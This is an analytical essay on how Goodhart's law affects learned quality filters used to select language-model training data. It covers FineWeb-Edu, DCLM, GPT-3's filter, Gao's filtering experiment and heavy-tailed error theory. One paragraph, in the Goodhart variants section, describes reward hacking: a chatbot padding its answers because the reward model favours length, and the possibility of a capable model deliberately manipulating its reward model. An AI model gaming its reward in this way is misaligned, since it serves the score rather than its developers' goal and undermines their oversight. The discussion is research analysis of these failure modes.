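# Goodhart's law in learned quality filters: when selecting documents by score stops selecting for quality

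## How a learned score decides which documents are kept

A learned quality filter scores every document in a large pool and keeps those that score well. The score comes from a model trained on examples of good documents or on another model's ratings, and it stands in for a judgement that nobody has time to make by hand. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use such filters to choose the web text their models learn from. Related scores rank legal documents, machine translations, conference papers and job applications. Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target, applies to all of these scores.

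In *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for choosing training text usually shortened to DCLM, researchers showed human raters a web page with a recipe for Chinese five-spice noodles as an example of a good training document. That page could still fail the filter for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) present in *The FineWeb Datasets*. A small model scores each page's text from 0 to 5 for educational value. The pipeline then rounds the score and keeps the page if the result is 3 or more, without anyone looking at it. If the model gave the recipe 2.4, the score would round to 2 and the pipeline would drop the page; at 2.6, it would keep it.

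The learned score is applied late in the process. Most pipelines start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and first apply simple rules to remove pages with blocked addresses, too much repetition, or the wrong language. For the open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), such rules removed 76% of the initial 252.6 billion documents, and an English-language check removed another 2.5%. Pipelines also remove duplicates. For FineWeb, these early steps left 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the educational filter cut that to 1.3 trillion, a keep fraction of about 9%.

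### Two ways to build a score

The older method needs no ratings. Developers assemble a reference set of documents they trust, draw a sample from the raw pool, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. A new page's score is the classifier's output, which is roughly the probability that the page came from the reference set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes such a filter, which OpenAI used for GPT-3. Its reference set contained Wikipedia, a corpus of books from the web, and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to.

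A page can score badly under this method just for being unlike the reference set, so the choice of examples matters. The DCLM researchers tested several choices with fastText, a simple classifier based on words and short runs of words. They trained each version on about 400,000 documents, half reference examples and half random web pages, then kept the top-scoring 10% of the pool and trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on it. The model scored 35.7 on CORE when the reference set was Wikipedia, and 41.0 when it was a mix of instruction-and-answer pairs and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five". CORE is an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

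FineWeb-Edu instead starts from a written description of quality, a rubric by Penedo and colleagues that adds up points. A page earns one point for some basic information on educational topics, even if it also contains advertisements, and a third point for introducing key concepts from school curricula in a coherent way. The fifth point goes to pages perfectly suited to teaching at primary or grade school. Penedo and colleagues chose that level to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, then used the rubric to rate 460,000 random pages.

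Rating everything that way would cost too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) puts the price of labelling FineWeb-Edu alone, the 9% that survived, at about $46 million with Google's Gemini Flash. So Penedo and colleagues used an off-the-shelf model to convert text into a list of numbers, and trained a linear regression to predict Llama's rating from those numbers. Scoring all 15 trillion tokens this way took 6,000 hours of GPU time.

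Later papers have reused this recipe. For its German corpus, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a newer Llama model to rate 500,000 pages, trained student models on the ratings, and set the cutoff for the educational score at 3. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) still used the original rubric, adding only a note about language.

### A chain of proxies

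FineWeb-Edu's makers wanted text that makes a language model better, but their filter judged the noodle document through a series of stand-ins for that goal, each of which can lose something. Their rubric was about usefulness in school teaching, which is different but plausibly related. A large model's ratings replaced a careful reading against the rubric, and a smaller model trained on those ratings replaced the large model. A threshold of 3 then turned the smaller model's score into a decision to keep or discard the document.

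People can check the ratings by applying the rubric themselves. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had master's students rate 100 pages, three students to a page. The human scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, a model closely related to the original rater. With the cutoff at 3, inflation of that size could admit many pages that people would reject. The figure does not apply to the average web page, though, because the researchers picked pages whose classifier scores changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. Human raters also disagree with each other. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), annotators' scores for the same document were within one point of each other for just over 60% of documents, and within two points for 86%.

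Penedo and colleagues report that the student, trained on Llama's ratings, reaches an F1 score of 82% at the cut of 3. F1 combines the share of passed pages that deserved to pass with the share of deserving pages that passed. Here, a page counts as deserving if Llama rated it 3 or higher, so the 82% measures how well the student copies Llama. If Llama overrates fluent advertising, a student that overrates it in the same way gets a higher F1, and a student with a perfect F1 would have copied every such mistake. The figure therefore doesn't support Penedo and colleagues' claim of strong performance in "distinguishing high-quality educational content".

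Their better evidence, which comes from outside the chain, is a comparison of two 1.71-billion-parameter models that were identical except for their training data. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, while the one trained on FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57% and 46%, respectively.

*MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a small language model from China, warns that a large model's ratings carry that model's biases. It therefore treats highly rated pages only as candidates for its classifier's positive examples. It trains a nearly finished language model on each group of candidates and keeps only the groups that improve the model. Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a comparable model from scratch.

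### Where to cut

A hard threshold keeps every document above a cutoff score and none below it. FineWeb-Edu fixes the cutoff at 3, so it keeps a larger share of a cleaner crawl. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 after training small models on data filtered at several cutoffs, because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and tests such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the sensible continuation of an everyday scene. DCLM instead keeps the top-scoring 10% of documents, so its cutoff changes with the pool, and the same page can pass in a poor crawl and fail in a good one.

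GPT-3's filter selected pages partly at random. For each page, it drew a number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 minus the page's score. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, a draw exceeds *x* with probability (1 + *x*)^−α, so a page with score *s* is kept with probability (2 − *s*)^−α. OpenAI set α, which controls the filter's strictness, to 9.

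| Score of the page | Chance of survival at α = 3 | Chance of survival at α = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.6% |
| 0.0 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's researchers wanted mostly high-scoring pages plus a few that looked unlike the reference set, and they chose α = 9 to match the scores that their classifier gave to WebText. If the classifier wrongly gives low scores to a whole kind of page, a hard cutoff removes that kind entirely, while the Pareto rule keeps a few examples. At α = 9, it keeps about one in 500 of the pages with a score of zero. *The Pile* (2021), an open training collection, used α = 3 and kept 23.9% of its Common Crawl pages; α = 9 would have kept 6.0%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) varied α to test how stricter filtering affects a trained model.

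### Selecting pages and training a writer

All of these filters choose among existing documents, so they can raise a collection's average score but not its highest score.

Training a model to write text that scores highly removes that ceiling. Chatbot developers train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn a higher reward. The chatbot's text changes with each round of training and can become unlike any text on which the reward model has been checked. Best-of-*n* falls between filtering and training. A model writes *n* candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This is still selection, but developers can enlarge the pool at will. Experiments with reward models have compared how much quality is lost with each method.

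### What counts as true quality

To show that a score no longer tracks quality, a study must compare it with another measure of quality. This can be human judgement of a sample, the performance of a model trained on the documents, or a later outcome, such as how well a hired applicant did the job. Outcomes are closest to what people care about in hiring or peer review, but they arrive late and are usually known only for those selected. An employer, for example, never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed.

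A filter that agrees more with human judgement can select worse training data. In the DCLM study, 16 AI students and professors marked 499 random documents as good or bad for training, with three people rating each document. The raters agreed with one another 71% of the time. The researchers scored each filter against the majority verdict by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random good document above a random bad one. AskLLM, which prompts a language model to say whether a document would be helpful, scored about 82%, while the best and worst fastText classifiers both scored about 73%. Yet the model trained on AskLLM's selection scored only about 28.5 on CORE, and several fastText selections gave more than 31. The document sample and the models (1 billion parameters) were small, but the result is enough to show that agreement with people does not prove that a filter selects useful training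 data. The researchers suspect that human curators would choose too narrow a range of documents.

Range is a property of a collection, not of any single page. In *What is data quality?*, Xie builds an argument against scoring pages one by one on this point. If the best page on the web existed in a million copies, a filter that picked the million highest-scoring pages would return that page a million times. Removing duplicates deals with that extreme case, but the value of a page still depends on which others are in the set. Xie concludes that quality is a property of the process that generates the data, and that the way to measure it is to train a model on the output and test the model on the tasks people want it for.

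That definition makes quality depend on which tests are used. In a comparison in *MiniCPM4*, FineWeb-Edu scored 10.8 points higher than FineWeb on the easier ARC questions but 2.8 points lower on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. If CommonsenseQA were the only test, the filter would count as harmful.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern worded the more familiar version, about measures that become targets, in 1997.

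Neither version explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. Its basic model works like a document filter. Someone who cannot observe the goal *G* keeps every case in which a metric *M* reaches a threshold *c*.

Random error in the score is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If *M* equals *G* plus a random error, the highest scores reflect both quality and luck. For example, a dull page on fractions might score well because it happens to share vocabulary with better pages. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a page that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. Stricter selection widens that gap, but average quality still rises with the threshold, so this simple kind of noise can explain disappointing gains but not a decline.

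*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats this variant as the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to mark the scores down. Marking every score down by the same proportion doesn't change the ranking, so a filter that keeps the top 10% still keeps the same pages. The correction changes the selection only if some scores are noisier than others. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects to calling this variant Goodhart's law, because the original law does not seem to have been about regression and any definition wide enough to include regression becomes very broad.

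Under extremal Goodhart, quality can fall as selection gets stricter. The link between score and quality holds over the observed range but fails beyond it, either because the learned relation was too simple or because a different process produces the extreme cases. Suppose that ordinary pages with a higher density of subject terms tend to teach better. In a pool of billions, the pages with the highest density may be lists of keywords, which were too rare in the training sample for the classifier to learn about them. A filter that keeps the top half of the pool would keep these lists along with many good pages, while one that keeps only the top thousandth might keep mostly lists.

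Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the proxy. For example, careful writers tend to use clear headings, so headings predict quality, but a tool that inserts headings into every page raises the scores without improving the explanations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also applies the term to selection. In its example, a reward model has learned to use length because informative answers tend to be long, so selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions and would class this mistake as regressional or extremal when the system only selects.

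Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. A site owner who wants advertising or propaganda in the training data of future models can find out what scores well and write accordingly. Sometimes the people who run the filter create the motive themselves, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which may be untrue, that officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A platform that paid writers for each page scoring 3 or more would similarly encourage them to write for the score.

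In reward hacking, a model in training raises its reward in ways that do not serve its developers' goal, as when a chatbot pads its answers because the reward model gives longer ones higher scores. The model need not intend this, since training strengthens whatever raised the score. A capable enough model might also manipulate the reward model deliberately, which would be adversarial Goodhart, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers its own models too weak for that. Reward hacking is therefore one form of Goodhart's law, and it requires a learner that can change its own output. A filter over a fixed pool of pages contains no such learner, so its poor selections must come from noise in the score, a weaker link between score and quality at the extremes, or the people who wrote the pages.

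## The case that hard selection on a proxy goes wrong

Suppose quality and score are each normally distributed across a pool of web pages, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.6. A page's expected quality is then 0.6 times its score, and its actual quality varies around that value with a standard deviation of 0.8. Keeping the top 10% of pages by score gives a mean score of 1.75 and a mean quality of 1.05. Keeping only the top 1% raises these means to 2.67 and 1.60.

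| Share of pages kept | Mean score | Mean quality | Gap | Correlation among kept pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 0.19 |

The gap between score and quality widens at every step, so this filter drifts. But quality also keeps rising, and fewer bad pages get through. About 9% of pages that score exactly 1.75 are worse than the average page in the pool, compared with about 2% of pages that score 2.67.

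The last column can mislead an engineer who compares scores with human ratings only on the kept pages. The engineer would find a correlation of 0.29 or 0.23 and might conclude that the filter had stopped working. Manheim and Garrabrant would count this as a Goodhart effect, because they define one as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal distributions the correlation shrinks to zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which further selection is useless, from a strong one, under which it does harm, and only the strong one is a reason to loosen a filter.

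Decision analysts call the widening gap the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 such options the expected disappointment is about 2.0, and with a million about 4.9.

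The disappointment shrinks when one option is better than the others. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 for true values one unit apart, more than double the figure they first published. The chooser in that case still picks the best option 73% of the time. In a post also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman likewise argues that the optimizer's decisions are fine and only the forecast is too optimistic. A team that predicted its language model's improvement from the mean score of its training pages would be disappointed in the same way, and would be wrong to respond by relaxing the cutoff.

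### What it takes for quality to fall

Raising a cutoff removes the pages that had only just passed. This lowers the average quality of the pages that stay only if the removed pages were better on average. In the normal example that never happens, because expected quality rises with the score across the whole range. Stricter filtering can do harm only if higher-scoring pages are worse over some range of scores near the top.

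Rare, very large errors can produce such a stretch. Suppose the pool above has a million pages, and a fault in text extraction adds 10 points to the score of one page in a thousand, regardless of its quality. The 1,000 affected pages have an average quality of 0. They make up 1% of the top 100,000 pages, where mean quality is still about 1.0, and 10% of the top 10,000, where it is about 1.5. They fill the entire top 1,000, so mean quality there is 0. A developer who tested only the first two cutoffs would see quality rise and could reasonably expect the third to raise it further.

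Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is an error independent of it, and ask what happens to the average of *V* among cases with *U* above a threshold *t*. The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A heavy tail is one that thins out more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error has a heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, then

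E[*V* | *X* + *V* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as *t* → ∞.

The top scorers end up no better than the pool average. The proof requires a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail. Power-law and log-normal distributions meet it. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential, as a normal distribution's is, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected cases grows without limit instead.

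*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online essay from which the paper grew, explains the difference by how a very high total arises. With two normal variables, an extreme value of either is so improbable that a very high total most likely comes from moderately large values of both. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from one enormous value than from two large ones. If errors have the heavier tail, that enormous value is nearly always an error.

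The selected set still can't be worse than the pool as long as errors are independent of quality, because a better page always needs less luck than a worse one to clear a given cutoff. "Catastrophic" here means only that all the benefit of filtering has gone. One reader of the essay objected to the word for that reason, and was told that it was chosen with the machine-learning term "catastrophic forgetting" in mind, in which a model loses a skill completely.

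For a developer, when the decline begins matters more than where it ends. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case where quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. As selection gets stricter, quality first rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level before any selection. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. This threshold is about half of the pool at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. A filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which keeps about 9%, would need about 0.996, which a learned quality filter is unlikely to reach. With normal errors, however, a correlation of only 0.6 was enough to make the top 1% better than the top 10%.

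The argument therefore depends on how the errors of real scoring models are distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They had a chatbot write 16,000 short texts, scored them with a reward model called Starling, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. An automated search for strings with unusually high rewards found only modest rewards. These tests measured the distribution of scores, which is only indirect evidence about the errors, and a web filter may not behave like a reward model. Still, the results don't support the idea that huge random errors are common.

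Kwa and colleagues add that a bounded reward, one with a maximum, would prevent the failure when developers train a chatbot. Bounding the scores doesn't help a filter that keeps the top 10%, because squeezing them into a fixed range leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Errors that go with low quality

Several readers thought independence was the essay's weakest assumption. One pointed out that a proxy usually fails in particular circumstances. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with more lifelike dummies than people. The essay left out this kind of failure because its authors couldn't find a simple way to model it, though they agreed that it is probably more important overall.

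Hard selection can fail even when error depends only slightly on quality. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed, and the scorer is perfect on every page more than one standard deviation from the average. On the middling pages in between, its errors are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The errors have no heavy tail and average zero at every level of quality. But an excellent page can score 4 only if its quality is four standard deviations above average, which is true of about one page in 30,000. A middling page can score 4 with an error of about 4, which is only two standard deviations.

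Middling pages therefore take over the top of the ranking. Working the example through, a filter that keeps 37% of the pool gets a mean quality of 0.74. One that keeps 14% gets 0.57, and one that keeps 5% gets 0.34. If the scorer had made the same errors on every page, keeping 5% would have given about 0.9, so its perfect judgement of the best pages makes the selection worse. (Kwa and colleagues put the eventual limit at 0. It is in fact 1, because the middling pages nearest the upper edge of their band need the least luck, but there is a ceiling either way.)

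If large errors go with low quality, stricter selection can also make average quality fall without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this happens because the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through another case, in which the size of the error depends on the goal. Giving the error a lighter tail then makes quality fall faster, the reverse of what we would expect if the error were independent of the goal. A developer therefore needs to know which pages have the large errors as well as how the errors are distributed.

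Imitation is the easiest way to picture errors of this kind. Suppose that a pool contains good pages, ordinary pages, and a few pages that copy the look of good ones without the substance. A filter with three possible thresholds might keep these numbers:

| Threshold | Good | Ordinary | Imitation | Share that is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4,000 | 9,450 | 500 | 29% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 200 | 450 | 75% |
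| Strict | 200 | 0 | 400 | 33% |

Moving from the loose threshold to the medium one removes 11,300 pages, of which only 18% are good, so the average improves. Moving from medium to strict removes another 2,050, and 88% of those are good. By then almost no ordinary pages are left to remove, and the imitations score too high to be removed.

For this to happen, the imitations must outscore nearly all the good pages. The strict threshold keeps 80% of the imitations that passed the loose one, but only 5% of the good pages. If imitations scored only as well as good pages, the share of good pages would climb towards 89% and stay there. An imitation could score higher because a real tutorial has digressions, odd formatting and the author's own habits, while a page generated from a template may contain little except the phrases that the classifier learned to score highly.

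A spot check at the loose threshold would give little warning. Imitations make up under 4% of that set, so someone who read 30 random pages would expect to find about one. At the strict threshold, imitations make up two thirds of the remaining pages. The strongest form of the case against hard selection is that a flaw too rare to matter in the pool can dominate the top of the ranking, while the developer sees the score rise throughout.

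Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) accept in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that harmful text could look identical to high-quality text, for example if it were well written but false. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. This is somewhat reassuring about the pool as a whole, but less so about its highest-scoring pages, where a small amount would be enough for hard selection to go wrong.

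### Gao's experiment

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, by Leo Gao of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, reports the founding experiment on language-model data. Developers at the time commonly assumed that discarding more low-scoring text would always leave better training data. By Gao's account, GPT-3's makers had discarded about 98.7% of their data without publishing a detailed analysis of how that affected the model.

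Gao copied GPT-3's filtering method as closely as possible. Gao trained a fastText classifier to distinguish unfiltered Common Crawl from OpenWebText2, an open re-creation of the WebText collection, then applied the Pareto rule from GPT-3 at six settings of α, its strictness parameter. For each setting, Gao filtered raw text until 40 GB had passed, about the amount developers usually used for models of this size.

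| α | Share of documents discarded | Raw text needed to fill 40 GB (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 70 GB |
| 2 | 64% | 110 GB |
| 3 | 76% | 170 GB |
| 4 | 83% | 240 GB |
| 5 | 88% | 320 GB |
| 8 | 93% | 580 GB |

The estimates in the last column assume that kept documents are of average length. Even the strictest setting keeps about one in 256 of the pages that the classifier scores at zero. These make up at most about 6% of the documents kept at that setting, so the resulting model was trained mostly on documents that scored well.

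Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set, with the same architecture and number of training steps, and tested each model on 13 tasks without further training. The tasks included HellaSwag, Winogrande and other tests of everyday reasoning, questions about science and mathematics, and LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

Average accuracy rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. Several tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend. Most of the others also rose and then fell, but they peaked at different levels of strictness. PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects, peaked at a different level from LAMBADA. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks questions about biomedical research, dropped much more suddenly than accuracy on the other tasks.

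The equal set sizes are the best feature of the design. A strict filter normally leaves less text, so a model trained on its output either sees less or repeats pages more often, and either could hurt it. Here every model trained on 40 GB for equally long, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall, and something about the selected text must have become less useful.

Gao tested whether the filter was dropping whole kinds of text. He trained a second classifier to tell BookCorpus2, a collection of books, from OpenWebText, and used it to measure the share of book-like text in each training set. If the filter favoured good writing in general, that share should have risen as the filter got stricter, since junk looks nothing like a book. If it favoured text that resembled OpenWebText, the share should have fallen.

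The book-like share stayed roughly constant until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents, and then fell sharply. When Gao repeated the test with abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, the decline began earlier. Both declines came before the drops on the related tasks. Accuracy on LAMBADA, whose passages resemble BookCorpus2, held up until the filter was discarding roughly another 20% of the pool, while accuracy on PubMedQA followed the loss of PubMed-like text more closely. Gao attributes the delay mainly to the tasks and the collections not being similar enough for the curves to match. A model may also be able to lose some book-like text before it performs worse.

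Using OpenWebText in both classifiers weakens the test. The filter selects text that resembles one version of that collection, and the second classifier measures how closely text resembles books rather than another version. Any set that becomes more like OpenWebText will therefore tend to look less like books, even if the filter has removed few books. The result does show that the filter favoured one style of text over others, as Gao wanted to establish, but it is weaker evidence about how much useful book-like text the models lost.

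*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports a similar bias in a newer filter, DCLM's fastText classifier. It compares web text chosen by the classifier with text chosen for variety. Models trained on the classifier's choice were significantly worse at predicting computer code, which suggests that the filter had left out pages containing code. Adding separate code data to the filtered text gave the best overall result of any mixture tested, so the filtered pages were evidently useful but incomplete as a training set.

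### Which kind of Goodhart's law was it?

Gao speculates that the fall comes from regressional Goodhart, the variant caused by random error in the score. That label doesn't fit the result, because Manheim and Garrabrant model the variant with normal noise, and under normal noise harder selection never lowers quality. Gao's later paper with two colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, makes the same point about reward models. If well-behaved noise were the only problem, true reward would always rise with the proxy, so the paper attributes the falls in its experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

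Gao's domain test found systematic error, in which the classifier marked down whole kinds of text for being unlike its reference set. Independent errors can also cause a fall if they are large enough, so the label could still fit if the noise were heavy-tailed. But random errors would have affected books, medical abstracts and blog posts alike, and left the mixture of text largely unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which a metric has several causes and only some of them relate to the goal. Here, a page's score reflects both how good it is and how closely it resembles pages that Reddit users linked to.

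Gao's explanation of the mechanism is more convincing than the name "Goodhart's law". It holds that strict filtering keeps documents with features "superficially resembling the high quality data", so poor pages that resemble good ones get through. The domain test supports a slightly different explanation, in which the kept pages may be perfectly good but are too much alike. Either problem would make a model worse. A careful reader would notice if the highest-scoring pages were poor, but might approve of every page and not notice what the collection lacked. Gao reports no human ratings of the kept pages, so the experiment can't settle how much each problem contributed.

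The series also cannot show how far quality fell, because its mildest setting already discarded 41% of documents and it includes no model trained on unfiltered text. Errors that are independent of a document's value can at worst bring a filter's output back to the quality of the unfiltered pool. If the model trained on the most strictly filtered text had done worse than one trained on raw text, either the errors must have been correlated with low value or the loss of variety must have outweighed any gain in quality.

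The evidence is also limited in other ways. Gao used one type of classifier, one reference set, one model size and one length of training. The error bars reflect the limited number of questions in each task, but not the variation from retraining the same model or drawing a different 40 GB of data. The finding that the most heavily filtered model was best on almost no tasks is weaker than it sounds, because if all six models were equally good, any given one would fail to come first on about five tasks in six. The rise and fall in the average over all 13 tasks is better evidence, and later papers usually cite it.

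Gao did not expect the thresholds to carry over to other classifiers, datasets or tasks, and warned that the effect may not matter in some settings. The experiment is a counterexample that disproves the assumption that stricter filtering is always better, but it does not show that a filter which discards 90% of its pool has gone too far. Researchers also disagree about what these classifiers select for. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that they improve models mainly by removing bad documents, and that resemblance to the reference set does not explain the gains.

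## The case that filters work by removing bad documents

In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) at Apple concluded that classifier-based filters help by removing bad documents. Many developers think of these filters as a way to find more web pages like the reference set, which is too small to train on by itself. The researchers tested this explanation and rejected it. Their filters improved the models, but some of the strictest ones kept text that was less like the reference set than the unfiltered pool was. They retitled the paper *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* when they revised it in June 2026.

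### What a perfect classifier rewards

To train the classifier, a developer shows it equal numbers of documents from the reference set and from the pool. Let p_ref(*x*) be the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set, and p_pool(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the pool. A perfect classifier would give the document the score

s(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / (p_ref(*x*) + p_pool(*x*)) = r(*x*) / (1 + r(*x*)), where r(*x*) = p_ref(*x*) / p_pool(*x*).

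The score increases with r, so sorting documents by score is the same as sorting them by r. A document can have a high r because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare in the pool.

Suppose a reference set is 60% news articles, 30% how-to guides and 10% worked solutions to exam problems, while the pool is 60% news, 39% guides and 1% solutions. The ratios of reference share to pool share are 1 for news, 0.77 for guides and 10 for solutions, which give scores of 0.50, 0.43 and 0.91. The top 1% of the pool by score is then all worked solutions, although they make up only 10% of the reference set.

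| Documents | News | Guides | Solutions | Share to swap to match the reference set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Whole pool | 60% | 39% | 1% | 9% |
| Top 10% of the pool | 90% | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Top 1% of the pool | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The whole pool resembles the reference set much more closely than either selection does. The classifier's scores are exactly right here, so the mismatch comes from keeping only the top-scoring documents.

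Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) make the same point with coin flips in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. From a pool of flips that are 90% heads, they want to select ten that look as if they came from a fair coin. Tails have the higher ratio, so picking the top ten gives ten tails. Importance sampling instead draws flips at random, with probability proportional to the ratio, and gives about as many heads as tails. In their simulation, the share of heads was 44% with a pool of 100 flips and 50% with a pool of 500. In the example above, importance sampling would return news, guides and solutions in the proportions 60, 30 and 10.

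Nait Saada and colleagues describe the top of the ranking as a filtered version of the reference set. The kept text is the reference set with each document weighted by 1/r if its ratio r clears the cutoff and by zero if it does not. In the example, the filter removes all guides once it keeps less than 61% of the pool, because guides are even more common in the pool than in the reference set. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarises the finding in the same way.

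Nait Saada and colleagues reason that this is an improvement because a web crawl contains a lot of noise, so the reference documents that look most like the crawl are probably the worst ones. This is plausible, but it is an assumption that does not follow from the derivation. The ratio measures how unusual a document is for the pool, and a document can be unusual for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, when the researchers used OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as the reference set, the classifier scored short texts higher because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages. Changing which lengths they took from OpenOrca did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when they also trained the classifier on shorter examples from the pool.

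### Better answers, worse predictions

The main experiment measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier set of ARC science questions, and loss on the reference set. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. If filters worked by imitation, accuracy and loss should improve together.

The pool was RedPajama-V2, which holds 32 trillion tokens of web text. A logistic regression supplied the score. Nait Saada and colleagues then trained 350-million-parameter models, each on 8 billion tokens, for a range of keep fractions. They never went so low that a model had to see the same text twice, so a shortage of data can't explain the results. They repeated the series with several reference sets:

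| Reference set | ARC-Easy accuracy as the filter got stricter | Loss on the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenOrca | generally rose | fell, then rose |
| KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers) | generally rose | fell, then rose |
| OpenHermes and ELI5 (the mix that DCLM used) | generally rose | fell, then rose |
| OpenWebMath (mathematical web pages) | rose, then dipped | fell, then rose |
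| ARC-Easy itself | rose | fell throughout |

When OpenOrca or KnowledgePile was the reference set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on the whole pool did. Filtering for text like OpenOrca still made the model better at school science.

A rising loss suggests that the selected text is moving away from the reference set. If a model learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the reference set would equal the reference set's entropy, which is fixed, plus the KL divergence from the reference set to the training text, which depends on the filter. A 350-million-parameter model learns far from perfectly, so its loss also depends on how easily it can learn each selection. The U-shape still makes sense without assuming perfect learning. Mild filtering removes spam and broken text that appears nowhere in the reference set, which brings the remaining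 text closer to it. Stricter filtering then starts to remove the kinds of ordinary text that the reference set contains.

To check this, the researchers split KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by classifier score and measured each model's loss on every group. As the filter got stricter, loss fell steadily on the top-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth, and the average over all ten groups was again U-shaped. This fits the account, but the same classifier chose the training text and sorted the reference set, so models trained on high-scoring web pages were bound to do better on high-scoring KnowledgePile documents.

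Another test is more informative because it uses a measure independent of the classifier. The researchers further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on either a whole reference set or only its top-scoring tenth, using the same number of tokens. Training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, while training on the full set did not. So the KnowledgePile documents the filter scored highest were more useful for those questions. The experiment did not test whether human readers would also consider them better.

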